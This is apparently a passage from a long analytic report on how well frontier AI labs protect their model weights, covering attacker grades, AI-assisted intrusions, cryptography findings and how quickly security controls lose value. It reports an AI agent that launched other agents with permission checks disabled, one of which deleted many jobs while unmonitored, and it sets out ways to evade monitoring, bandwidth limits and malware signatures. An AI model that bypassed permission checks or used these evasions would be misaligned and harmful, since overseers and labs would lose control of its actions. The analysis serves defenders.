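Now suppose AI makes 20 of the professionals as capable as a syndicate. The expected number becomes

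180 × 0.001 + 20 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.38

The risk more than triples, even though nine in ten professionals are no more capable than before. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a lab can't wait until the typical lone hacker becomes dangerous. A lab that chose SL2 because it expected only OC2 attackers would need many of the SL3 measures against those same attackers.

The change also affects how a lab responds to a break-in. Investigators used to treat a skilled, persistent attack as a sign of a well-funded group, perhaps an intelligence service. If a lone criminal can now carry out the same kind of attack, a lab that assumes espionage may fail to prepare for a ransom demand. The opposite mistake is worse, because a lab that assumes the attacker is an ordinary criminal may stop investigating after closing the obvious way in, when a state's hackers still have another.

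### What a small group with AI still lacks

A group that performs like OC3 at exploiting software may still be OC2 in other respects. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) defines OC5 partly by infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades, which a downloaded model doesn't provide.

Insiders are the clearest example of an advantage that states have and AI doesn't give criminals. A state can recruit a student, then wait until a lab hires them and gives them access to something valuable. It can also pressure an employee's relatives back home. AI can help a criminal find unhappy employees and write to them, but it can't give the criminal someone the lab already trusts.

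Similarly, physical access requires someone to enter a building and plant a microphone, or to tamper with a server before it reaches the data centre. An AI model can plan these operations, but a small group still needs people willing to carry them out and risk arrest. A state can protect its officers from prosecution at home, and often has companies and officials along the supply chain who can help.

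An institution's patience is different from an AI agent's ability to work day and night. An intelligence service can pay a team for years without a result, keep a zero-day unused until the right moment, and leave hidden access alone for months. The 2025 campaign showed signs of this patience, as the operators apparently handed access to other teams once they had collected what they wanted. Criminals need income and have partners who may talk, so they have more reason to act quickly. Current attack software also makes them conspicuous because, according to the NCSC, its activity is noisy and easy to detect.

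A planner can therefore adjust RAND's grades for each method of attack instead of raising a group's grade across the board. For software exploits, stolen passwords and phishing, it makes sense to treat an OC2 attacker as OC3. For planted insiders and data centre break-ins, the old grade is still reasonable. States also gain from AI, and the contest results suggest their experts may gain more than anyone else, so the gap between the top grades could even widen.

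### Are ordinary controls enough?

Many security professionals think the alarm about AI is overdone. Their best evidence is that attackers still exploit familiar weaknesses, such as passwords left in published code, badly configured systems and missing updates. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses it has seen attackers exploit with AI agents are new, and that good security practice can prevent nearly all of these attacks. Anthropic agrees that the attacks in its September report are of familiar kinds.

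In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) interviewed several specialists who hold this view. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne argues that people are using cybersecurity as an excuse for claims of AI doom, when businesses should be strengthening their systems. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says companies can limit what AI agents may do and watch for unusual behaviour. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, rejects a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of AI agents could soon take over the internet. He says the warning leaves out how the swarm would break in, survive or escape the police.

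Much of this criticism concerns AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. A lab can accept all of it and still worry about people who use AI to steal. The NCSC's evidence is more relevant to theft, and it gives a lab good reason to complete basic security measures before buying more unusual ones.

Basic measures now have to be nearly complete. Suppose a lab has 10,000 passwords, keys and settings, and 99.9 percent of them are secure. A human intruder with time to check 500 at random has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten mistakes. An AI agent that checks all 10,000 finds every mistake it can recognise. If the lab fixes nine of the ten, the human's chance falls to 5 percent, but the agent still gets in. The NCSC warns that an attacker can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

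Some attackers also look for or exploit weaknesses that weren't already known. The hacktivist exploited an undocumented WordPress flaw. The Chinese-speaking group with the two undergraduates used an automated search to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. Exploiting a software flaw is a familiar kind of attack. Installing updates doesn't stop a zero-day, but other controls, such as separating networks and watching for intruders, may still work.

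Evidence from ordinary companies also has limited relevance to a lab that already does the basics well. Attackers have little reason to use a zero-day on a company that left its password in public code, so the attacks seen so far are weak evidence of what the same people would try against a harder target. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to get it failed.

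## How well are the leading labs protected now?

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep most criminals away from their model weights, but not hackers working for a capable state. Anthropic says this about itself, and says it may not be able to stop employees with access to the weights either. The main evidence for OpenAI is a newspaper report from December 2026.

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, the RAND level that should stop a crime syndicate (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Neither company has reached SL4 or SL5, the levels for state attackers.

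Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully" at SL3. Rosen thinks they need to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees reach sensitive information (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These steps could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs' spending on security doesn't match what they say about the risks, and that they should have to do more.

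Anthropic disputes this account of the assessments and says RAND made them without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

Anthropic's objection makes the rating less certain, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low. Outside assessors can read what a company publishes, talk to people who have worked there and see which of its systems face the internet. They can't check whether a particular server has the settings that company policy requires. They may miss protections the company keeps secret, or a forgotten server with no protection.

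This kind of assessment is probably too imprecise to distinguish a company at SL3 from one just below it. The conclusion about states is more reliable. An OC4 attacker has ten times the people and money of an OC3 group, as well as a state's resources, so the assessors would have to be wrong by a lot for either company to be at SL4.

Faisal gives the result of the reviews but not the method, so it is unclear whether the reviewers checked the companies against RAND's 2024 list of measures or asked whether the companies would stop today's crime syndicates. Only the second kind of rating accounts for improvements in attackers' abilities.

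A lab that actually meets SL3 can still be breached. Suppose SL3 means stopping nine in ten OC3 attempts, and five OC3 groups each try once a year. If their chances of success are independent, at least one group will succeed in about 41 percent of years.

### Whom Anthropic plans to stop

Anthropic protects its most capable models under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier in its own safety policy. ASL-3 is a different standard from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. ASL-3 also covers safeguards against misuse by customers, and Anthropic sets its scope.

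Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a programme to protect ASL-3 weights from most attackers who don't work for a state, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The programme doesn't cover attackers with a state's resources or "sophisticated insiders".

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The definition is based on permissions rather than skill, so it includes an ordinary engineer who can request an hour on one of those systems, even if they have no training in espionage.

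The table sets Anthropic's scope beside the closest of RAND's attacker grades. The matches are approximate because Anthropic doesn't use RAND's grades here.

| Attacker | Within the scope of ASL-3? | Closest RAND grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists and cybercriminals | Yes | OC1 to OC3 |
| Corporate spies | Yes | OC3 |
| Employees who can't get access to systems that process weights | Yes | OC3 |
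| Employees who have such access or can request it | No | OC3 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | No | OC4 |
| State programmes that target Anthropic | No | OC4 and OC5 |

RAND's OC3 grade includes a single insider, so a lab that can't promise to stop its own engineers can't guarantee SL3. Anthropic says it aims for roughly SL3 against outsiders and less than that against its own staff, which therefore fits the December rating quite well. This is some reassurance that the rating is about right, since Anthropic knows its own systems. But the rating and Anthropic's description aren't independent, because RAND's assessors could read Anthropic's public risk reports.

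An attacker who is out of scope still faces defences. For example, Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, which hinders a lone insider whether or not the policy promises to stop one. When Anthropic calls attackers out of scope, it is saying that it can't count on such measures to stop them.

### What changed between February and August

Anthropic kept the same scope in its August 2026 risk report but was more direct about the limits of its security, according to ai.rud.is. In February it wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day chains (attacks that link several unknown flaws) would take more investment than it had made so far. In August it added that no frontier model developer meets that standard.

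Anthropic's admissions about its own security weaknesses are credible because it gains little from making them. Its claims about its competitors are less reliable, since it can't inspect their systems and its own weaknesses look more acceptable if every lab shares them.

Anthropic's February and August reports list the same ten security controls. In February, Anthropic marked one redaction in the list, on the rule about a second employee's approval. In August, it withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Withholding them makes sense because attackers could use the caveats to find weak points. But outsiders now see the controls without most of their known limits, and can't tell whether the controls got weaker or Anthropic wrote down more of the problems.

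The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that the August report covers the period to 15 July. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the first break-ins by its own models during testing. A month later, it wrote that improving its defences was even more urgent than it had believed.

### The hardening effort of spring 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains what the company did between the two risk reports. In early April, its security team concluded that Anthropic's exposure "was growing faster than our defenses". Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees were running so many autonomous AI agents that ordinary access controls and monitoring no longer worked well. The company was also adding computing infrastructure quickly.

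Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and made internal services check each other's identity before communicating. Before these changes, some accounts presumably had more access than they needed, and some clusters presumably allowed outbound connections unless a rule forbade them. These were sizeable gaps for a company whose models had been under ASL-3 protection for almost a year.

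The changes should make theft harder, though the list doesn't show by how much. Anthropic thinks Mythos attracts well-resourced attackers, but even with these changes it doesn't claim that it can stop the best-resourced ones.

The spring effort also paid too little attention to the environments in which outside firms test Anthropic's models, and several of the later incidents happened there. Anthropic found that it had mostly relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. RAND calls for two independent layers at SL3. This shows how a company that believes in layered defence can end up with one layer in a place that few people were thinking about, but it isn't evidence about the servers that hold the weights, because the test environments belonged to other companies.

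Anthropic's internal monitoring also had gaps. ai.rud.is describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. None of these agents were monitored, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

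This was an accident, but a thief could exploit the same gap, and if the thief only copied files, colleagues would have no missing jobs to alert them. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. In February and March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

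In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says that by January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage. By July 2027 it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. In October it added physical security to that work because it is building more of its own data centres.

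Labs are further from having networks with no outside connection, which RAND's 2024 list requires at SL5 for weights outside production use. In May, Anthropic doubted these were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on bringing physical security to the same level.

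### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and wrote that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect". Earlier that month, it had narrowed the security part of the standard. Until 14 May, the only insiders it left out of scope were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's control. Anthropic then changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026).

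An outside critic later argued publicly that Anthropic was violating its own policy. Anthropic sells its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights are on those companies' machines. The critic thought these providers almost certainly didn't meet the ASL-3 standard, and that a provider determined to take the weights from its own machines could probably do so. If ASL-3 committed Anthropic to protecting the weights from corporate spies, then by this argument it was failing to do so.

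A person at Anthropic disagreed, saying their impression was that the company was highly protected against every group within its scope, including cloud employees who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. They added that a theft by someone outside the scope would still be a security incident. The reply was not an official finding, and the person admitted not knowing all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security. Another person at the company replied briefly that the 14 May change dealt with the criticism.

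Much of the disagreement is about whether the people who run a cloud provider count as insiders. If they do, the May 2025 change excludes them and Anthropic kept its word. But its promise then leaves out people with the means and motive to take the weights, some at companies that build competing models. The critic first estimated that there were hundreds of these people, then conceded there might be only tens. If they don't count as insiders, Anthropic has to be able to stop them. On another reading, the policy supports this second view, because it treats data centres as third-party environments and requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the standard there.

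Nobody has settled the question publicly. Anthropic would have to explain what a cloud provider's staff can and can't do with the machines, which would also help attackers. The question is now harder to answer because the current version of Anthropic's policy no longer defines ASL-3 by a specific list of required controls.

Weights on a provider's machines are only as safe as that provider makes them, so a security planner has to plan for a dishonest or careless provider, regardless of who was right about the wording.

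### Researchers who broke in with AI

In the autumn of 2026, two small groups of security researchers showed that outsiders could use AI to get into the leading labs. Neither group showed that it could have stolen a model.

Three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). RAND describes an OC3 operation as having ten experienced professionals, so the break-in suggests that a group well below OC3 in size can get past the outer defences of one of the richest AI companies. But breaking into a company is usually only the first step in stealing its model weights, and this intrusion doesn't show that the three researchers could have done the rest.

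The security startup Cathedral said its AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. eSecurity Planet reported the case in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026).

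The two companies agree that the agents got in, but disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral should have done it. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the risk and broke the rules of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral says it followed the standards for security research. Each has a commercial interest in its position, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

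Salary records and messages can help a spy looking for recruits work out who has access to what, who earns less than their colleagues and who is unhappy. Researchers also discuss their methods in internal messages, so a thief might find research insights there without getting access to the weights. There is no sign that Cathedral's agents found any, but Anthropic's assurance about weights and source code doesn't rule out this kind of loss.

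Twelve hours is well within the several days that RAND allows even an OC1 attacker, but this wasn't an OC1 attack, because Cathedral's staff are professionals who had built their agents beforehand. As with the Firefox exploits, the preparation probably cost far more than the attack. A lab should expect the same from criminals, with the first group to build good agents spending heavily to do so and then little on each target.

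We also can't tell from two successes how often such attempts succeed. Failed attempts to break into OpenAI don't make the news, and if fifty teams tried and two got in, the labs' defences did fairly well. On the other hand, researchers have good reason to stop early, because they want credit and want to avoid prosecution. A criminal who got as far as Cathedral's agents would have kept going, at least until Anthropic noticed.

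### Spies and employees

Some of the labs' newest precautions concern staff and offices. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

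The labs have reason to worry about the people they employ. Before its shares went on sale in November, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure its employees. ASL-3 does not cover attacks by such an employee once they can request access to the right systems.

In October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used, TechSpot reported. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. Even without access to weights, someone could use such a device to record conversations about how the next model works.

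Hiring former spies and installing turnstiles suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic now take state espionage seriously, though outsiders cannot easily judge how well these measures work. Neither company can yet promise to stop such espionage.

### The other labs

The December ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Meta's closed building helps keep people from walking in, but that is only one part of security. Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can stop the strongest attackers applies to all three companies, but it is an outsider's judgement of them. A planner should treat the three companies' level of security as unknown, and not assume that a large technology company is safer or a younger one less safe.

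This uncertainty matters to every lab because, if several labs have models of similar ability, a thief will target the one that is easiest to rob. A lab that reaches SL4 protects its own weights, but the world is not much safer if a competitor with an equally dangerous model is still at SL2.

The ratings don't cover Chinese developers either. Some of them, including Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, have less to protect because they publish the weights of many of their models. They still have to guard their research methods and unreleased models. For example, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for about two weeks after announcing it, so a thief who took the weights on the first day would have had them about two weeks before the public.

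## Which security measures lose their value as attackers improve, and how fast?

Security measures lose value fastest when they rely on attackers being slow, unskilled or easy to recognise. Measures that limit what anyone can do, however skilled, keep their value longer. For most measures, nobody has measured how fast they lose value.

Depreciation is the loss of a measure's protective value over time, here because attackers improve. Suppose a measure stops 80 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and two years later the same measure, still in perfect working order, stops 40 percent. It has lost half its value. If the loss is steady, the share it stops after time t is

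v(t) = v₀ × (1/2)^(t / h)

where v₀ is the share it stopped at first and h is its half-life, in this case two years.

How fast a security measure loses value depends partly on how long a human expert needs to get past it, so a lab can't use AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months as the half-life of all its defences. A rise in the models' time horizon from one hour to four could wipe out most of the value of a measure that takes an expert three hours to get past, but it would change almost nothing for one that takes 300 hours. Some measures also fail all at once, which a half-life describes badly.

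### Less time to install a patch

A patch protects those who install it but also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, reported in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Organisations patch much more slowly. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to exploit.

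RAND's SL1 list calls for IT staff to install updates within two weeks, a measure that protects less as attacks come sooner. When attacks came after 63 days, staff who took the full two weeks still finished seven weeks early. When attacks come after five days, the same schedule leaves the flaw exposed to attack for nine days. GLM-5.3's fastest working attack on Firefox took 12 hours, and at that speed the flaw would be exposed for 13.5 days.

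Mandiant's figures are among the few measured rates in this field, but they cover only flaws that attackers went on to exploit. Most of the fall in the average came before AI models could write working exploits, so AI didn't cause that part. Any estimate of how much AI has shortened the average since then is a guess. The Firefox result shows what is possible against one program, not what usually happens.

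### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. According to The Next Web, security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

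OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists every PHP version since 5.4.0, released in 2012, as vulnerable. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that PHP's small team of maintainers had known of the bug for two years. Websites had been relying on attackers not finding it, and that protection disappears once a model can search the code with little effort.

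Word of the flaws leaked before the patches were ready. The first request resembling an exploit reached OffSeq's honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks, about 16 hours before the patches came out. Even an organisation that installed them immediately would have been too late to block that request. A different form of the attack arrived within about three hours of the patches' release.

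The damage was smaller than many people feared. OffSeq saw attempts from only nine internet addresses in 48 hours, and its decoys couldn't show whether an attempt would have worked. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no mass exploitation. Ferreira's headline of 4 November described the exploit as ravaging servers, but neither OffSeq nor SC Media UK recorded damage on that scale in October.

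*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) examines whether the response to PHP2Shell was excessive. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily limited access to their sites. There were few attacks, but that doesn't prove these organizations overreacted. The emergency also prompted mass patching worldwide (Kerner, 2026, *PHP2Shell explained*), and the patching may have left attackers with fewer targets.

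The patches didn't end the problem either, because in November researchers disclosed another flaw, phpAfterShell, that reopened the same path of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). An attacker could trigger the flaw when PHP was interrupted while overwriting a visitor's session data. An organisation that had fully patched in October was exposed again about a month later.

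The BBC's decision to cut off access to a system is a useful precedent for labs, because this works before a patch exists and without knowing exactly where the flaw is. A lab that can cut off access within minutes depends less on how quickly anyone writes a patch, although AI may speed up patch writing too.

### Malware that AI rebuilds

Antivirus software traditionally recognises malware by its signature, a pattern that defenders extract from a captured copy. Each new signature used to force attackers to rebuild their tools before they could safely use them again.

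The Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report used AI agents to check whether security products detected any of its malware. If one did, the agents modified, rebuilt and retested the malware until no product detected it, then placed the new version on disposable servers, ready for use. Some of the group's Windows malware also blocked security updates on victims' machines to keep them from receiving new detection signatures.

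A signature stays useful for roughly as long as the attacker needs to rebuild what it detects. Suppose rebuilding by hand takes three weeks and an AI agent does it in an hour. The signature's useful life then falls by a factor of about 500. These times are invented, since Anthropic doesn't report how long each rebuild took. Anthropic says only that capable attackers can "at least in theory" get past detections faster than defenders develop them.

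Security software that watches what programs do should stay useful longer than software that checks what they look like. Attackers can rebuild a malicious program so that it looks different, but it still has to read stored passwords or contact an outside server. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at avoiding detection than GPT-5.6 Sol, which fits this view. But attackers can also hide by using a stolen access key, which makes their activity appear to come from the key's real owner.

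Obscurity may be losing its value fastest. Unusual internal software used to help protect a lab because an intruder needed weeks to understand it. Anthropic's investigators saw criminals give this work to AI, often without understanding the victim's systems themselves, and concluded that obscurity no longer protects anything connected to the internet.

Security products can help a lab notice attackers, but attackers can also exploit flaws in those products to get in. The Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had AI agents unpack the software of network and security appliances, look for likely flaws, write exploits, and revise each one until it worked on copies in a test environment. The group confirmed several previously unknown vulnerabilities in one of its main targets, a major intrusion detection product.

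### Attacks that finish before people respond

An alert helps only if someone acts on it before the intruder finishes. Suppose a lab's security team needs four hours to notice an intruder, work out what is happening and shut them out. The team has time to stop an intrusion that takes three days or even six hours, but not one that takes three hours. The value of alerts can therefore stay almost unchanged for years and then collapse after a fairly small increase in attackers' speed.

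Some criminals are already this fast. A security team that needed four hours to respond would have been too late to stop the three-hour takeover of a victim's cloud systems. Anthropic also describes a theft from a business software company in which the attackers went from first access to bulk copying of data within hours. In another case, attackers extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. These are notable cases, so they show the speed of the fastest attackers rather than the average.

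Hiring more people to read alerts has limits. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described an AI supervisor that monitors employees' coding agents for signs of misbehaviour and raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other models removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read about 20 full records a week. The supervisor is meant to detect misbehaving AI, not human thieves, but a team watching for intruders also has more alerts than it can review when software acts much faster than people can read.

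### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Encryption and digital signatures on the internet mostly depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, which is widely used, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem. Either method can protect data for decades and then lose its value in a day if someone finds a fast way to solve its problem.

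AI had produced smaller results of this kind by the summer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a new signature scheme, and found a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run it on a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours. Checking the AES result takes more expert work.

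On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the US government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand a future quantum computer that could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. In the notice, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA said the move was also urgent because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use.

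Several organisations issued statements that week, and some reports mixed them up:

- On 2 December, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director jointly said that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".
- On the same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They announced no discovery of their own.
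- On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, without the other six, said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also moved up their own systems' switch to post-quantum standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. A presidential order from June had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

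### What is and isn't broken

The two companies say their findings do not affect the post-quantum standards published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian cryptography standards. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA.

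*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' guesses about what is affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, infers from the NSA's guidance that someone has found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, the most prominent of these curves, is broken. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, was briefed by those involved and advises people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

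The NSA's guidance is weak evidence for any of this. The NSA told operators to remove several methods, but it hadn't approved any of them for national security systems and didn't say that anyone had broken them. It also suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which would be odd advice if the discoveries had defeated RSA altogether.

Cryptographers also call a method broken when an attack is faster than the method is supposed to allow, even if nobody could carry it out. The best publicly known attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be more than 250 million times faster, yet a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If the secret attack is like this hypothetical one, a lab has lost some safety margin but little actual protection. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, accordingly calls the migration a strategic priority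 and not a tactical emergency. The experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised companies to move quickly.

A practical attack on elliptic curves would affect a lab's logins, software updates and encrypted traffic. Many hardware security keys, the small devices that staff use to log in, sign with P-256. Software updates often carry elliptic-curve signatures, so an attacker might be able to disguise malware as a genuine update. An attacker could also decrypt traffic recorded earlier, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Switching to a new encryption method wouldn't protect traffic that had already been recorded. Recorded model weights would lose most of their commercial value within months,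 but a record of who works on what could help a spy for years.

Anthropic and OpenAI point out that the weaknesses have always existed. A security measure with such a weakness loses its value when the first attacker finds it, possibly long before the measure's owner learns of it. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

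The replacement could lose value too. Most of NIST's post-quantum standards rely on lattices, another family of mathematical problems. On 30 November, Anthropic published separate research on lattices. It said the findings had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered the company's long-term confidence in some of them. NIST (2026) assessed the research and remains confident in its standards. A lab can't know how long any one method will last, but the ability to replace a method quickly keeps its value. Otto (2026) also emphasises this ability as the measure of readiness in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

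### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls that protect its model weights. The table sorts them by how much each relies on attackers lacking skill or speed. The grades are judgements based on Anthropic's short descriptions, and nobody has measured them.

| Control | Reliance on weak attackers | How a better attacker could get round it |
|---|---|---|
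| Limits on how fast data can leave | Low | Hide a slow transfer, or find another way out |
| Approval by a second employee | Low | Deceive the second employee, or take over both accounts |
| Hardware security keys for logging in | Low | Steal access after the login, or trick someone into approving a genuine one |
| Only approved devices can reach the weights | Medium | Take over an approved laptop, or register a new device |
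| Only approved software runs on staff devices | Medium | Misuse an approved program, or exploit a flaw in one |
| Sensitive actions only from approved network locations | Medium | Work from a machine already inside |
| No copying of weights to outside cloud storage | Medium | Find a gap in the rules, or send the data elsewhere |
| Separate networks for systems of different sensitivity | Medium | Exploit the connections between them |
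| Privileged users log in again every hour | High | Finish within the hour |
| Central monitoring for unusual activity | High | Imitate normal work, or act before anyone responds |

The rule allowing only approved software works well against the Russian group's method. Rebuilding a malicious program gets it past signature checks, which block only programs known to be bad, but the program still isn't on the approved list, however many times AI rebuilds it. The weakness of the rule is flaws in the approved software itself, which AI is getting better at finding.

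Requiring a new login every hour protects less against faster attackers because they can do more before the login expires. In the three-hour cloud takeover, an hourly limit would have interrupted the criminals at least twice. If AI let them work four times as fast, they could finish in 45 minutes, before their login expired.

Attackers have already got round measures similar to some of those with low or medium reliance. The Russian group mainly used a type of phishing in which the victim logs in on the real website and unknowingly authorises the attacker's session. A hardware key that rejects fake login pages doesn't help much against this, because the page is real. The group then used AI to register its own devices with the victims' organisations, and limiting access to approved devices doesn't work if attackers can get their own devices approved.

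### What a bandwidth limit can and can't do

A limit on outgoing data is the clearest example of a measure that doesn't depend on skill. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the only way out is a connection that carries 10 megabits per second. Copying them takes

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) / (10⁷ bits per second) = 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 18.5 days. A hobbyist and an intelligence service both have to wait that long, and better AI doesn't shorten it.

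AI can change the chance that nobody notices. If the lab has a chance q of detecting the transfer on any given day, and the days are independent, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability

(1 − q)^18.5

With a 20 percent daily chance of detection, the thief succeeds 1.6 percent of the time. If AI helps disguise the transfer and the daily chance falls to 5 percent, the thief succeeds 39 percent of the time. The lab is then about 24 times as likely to lose its weights, even though the bandwidth limit still works as designed. The lab would have to cut the connection to 2.3 megabits per second to restore the original odds, which would stretch the theft to about 80 days.

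The thief can also try to get around the limit. Using ten such connections at once would cut the time to under two days. Storing each number in the weights with a quarter of the digits would cut it to less than five days, but would somewhat reduce the model's quality. A person could also carry the weights out on a disk. The limit is almost useless for protecting research insights, because a thief can send out a one-megabyte document describing a new training method in less than a second.

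RAND's SL4 measure is far stricter. It caps outgoing data at 5 percent of the weights' size per year, so a full copy would take 20 years, by which time the model would be worthless. For a 2-terabyte model, the cap averages only about 3 kilobytes per second, which might be enough for a small research group reading text answers but not for a service with thousands of customers. A lab that sells access has to let much more data out, and a thief can try to hide stolen weights in it.

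The bandwidth limit also keeps other measures useful. A response team that needs four hours cannot stop a three-hour theft, but it has plenty of time if the last step takes 18 days and someone notices it.

### Do structural measures last?

Security planners often recommend structural measures: isolating systems, giving few people access, requiring approval from two people, and running less code. These measures remove opportunities for attack, so they should lose value more slowly than measures that try to recognise attackers. The attacks on Firefox offer some support for this, since an extra layer of protection in the browser delayed GLM-5.3 but didn't stop it.

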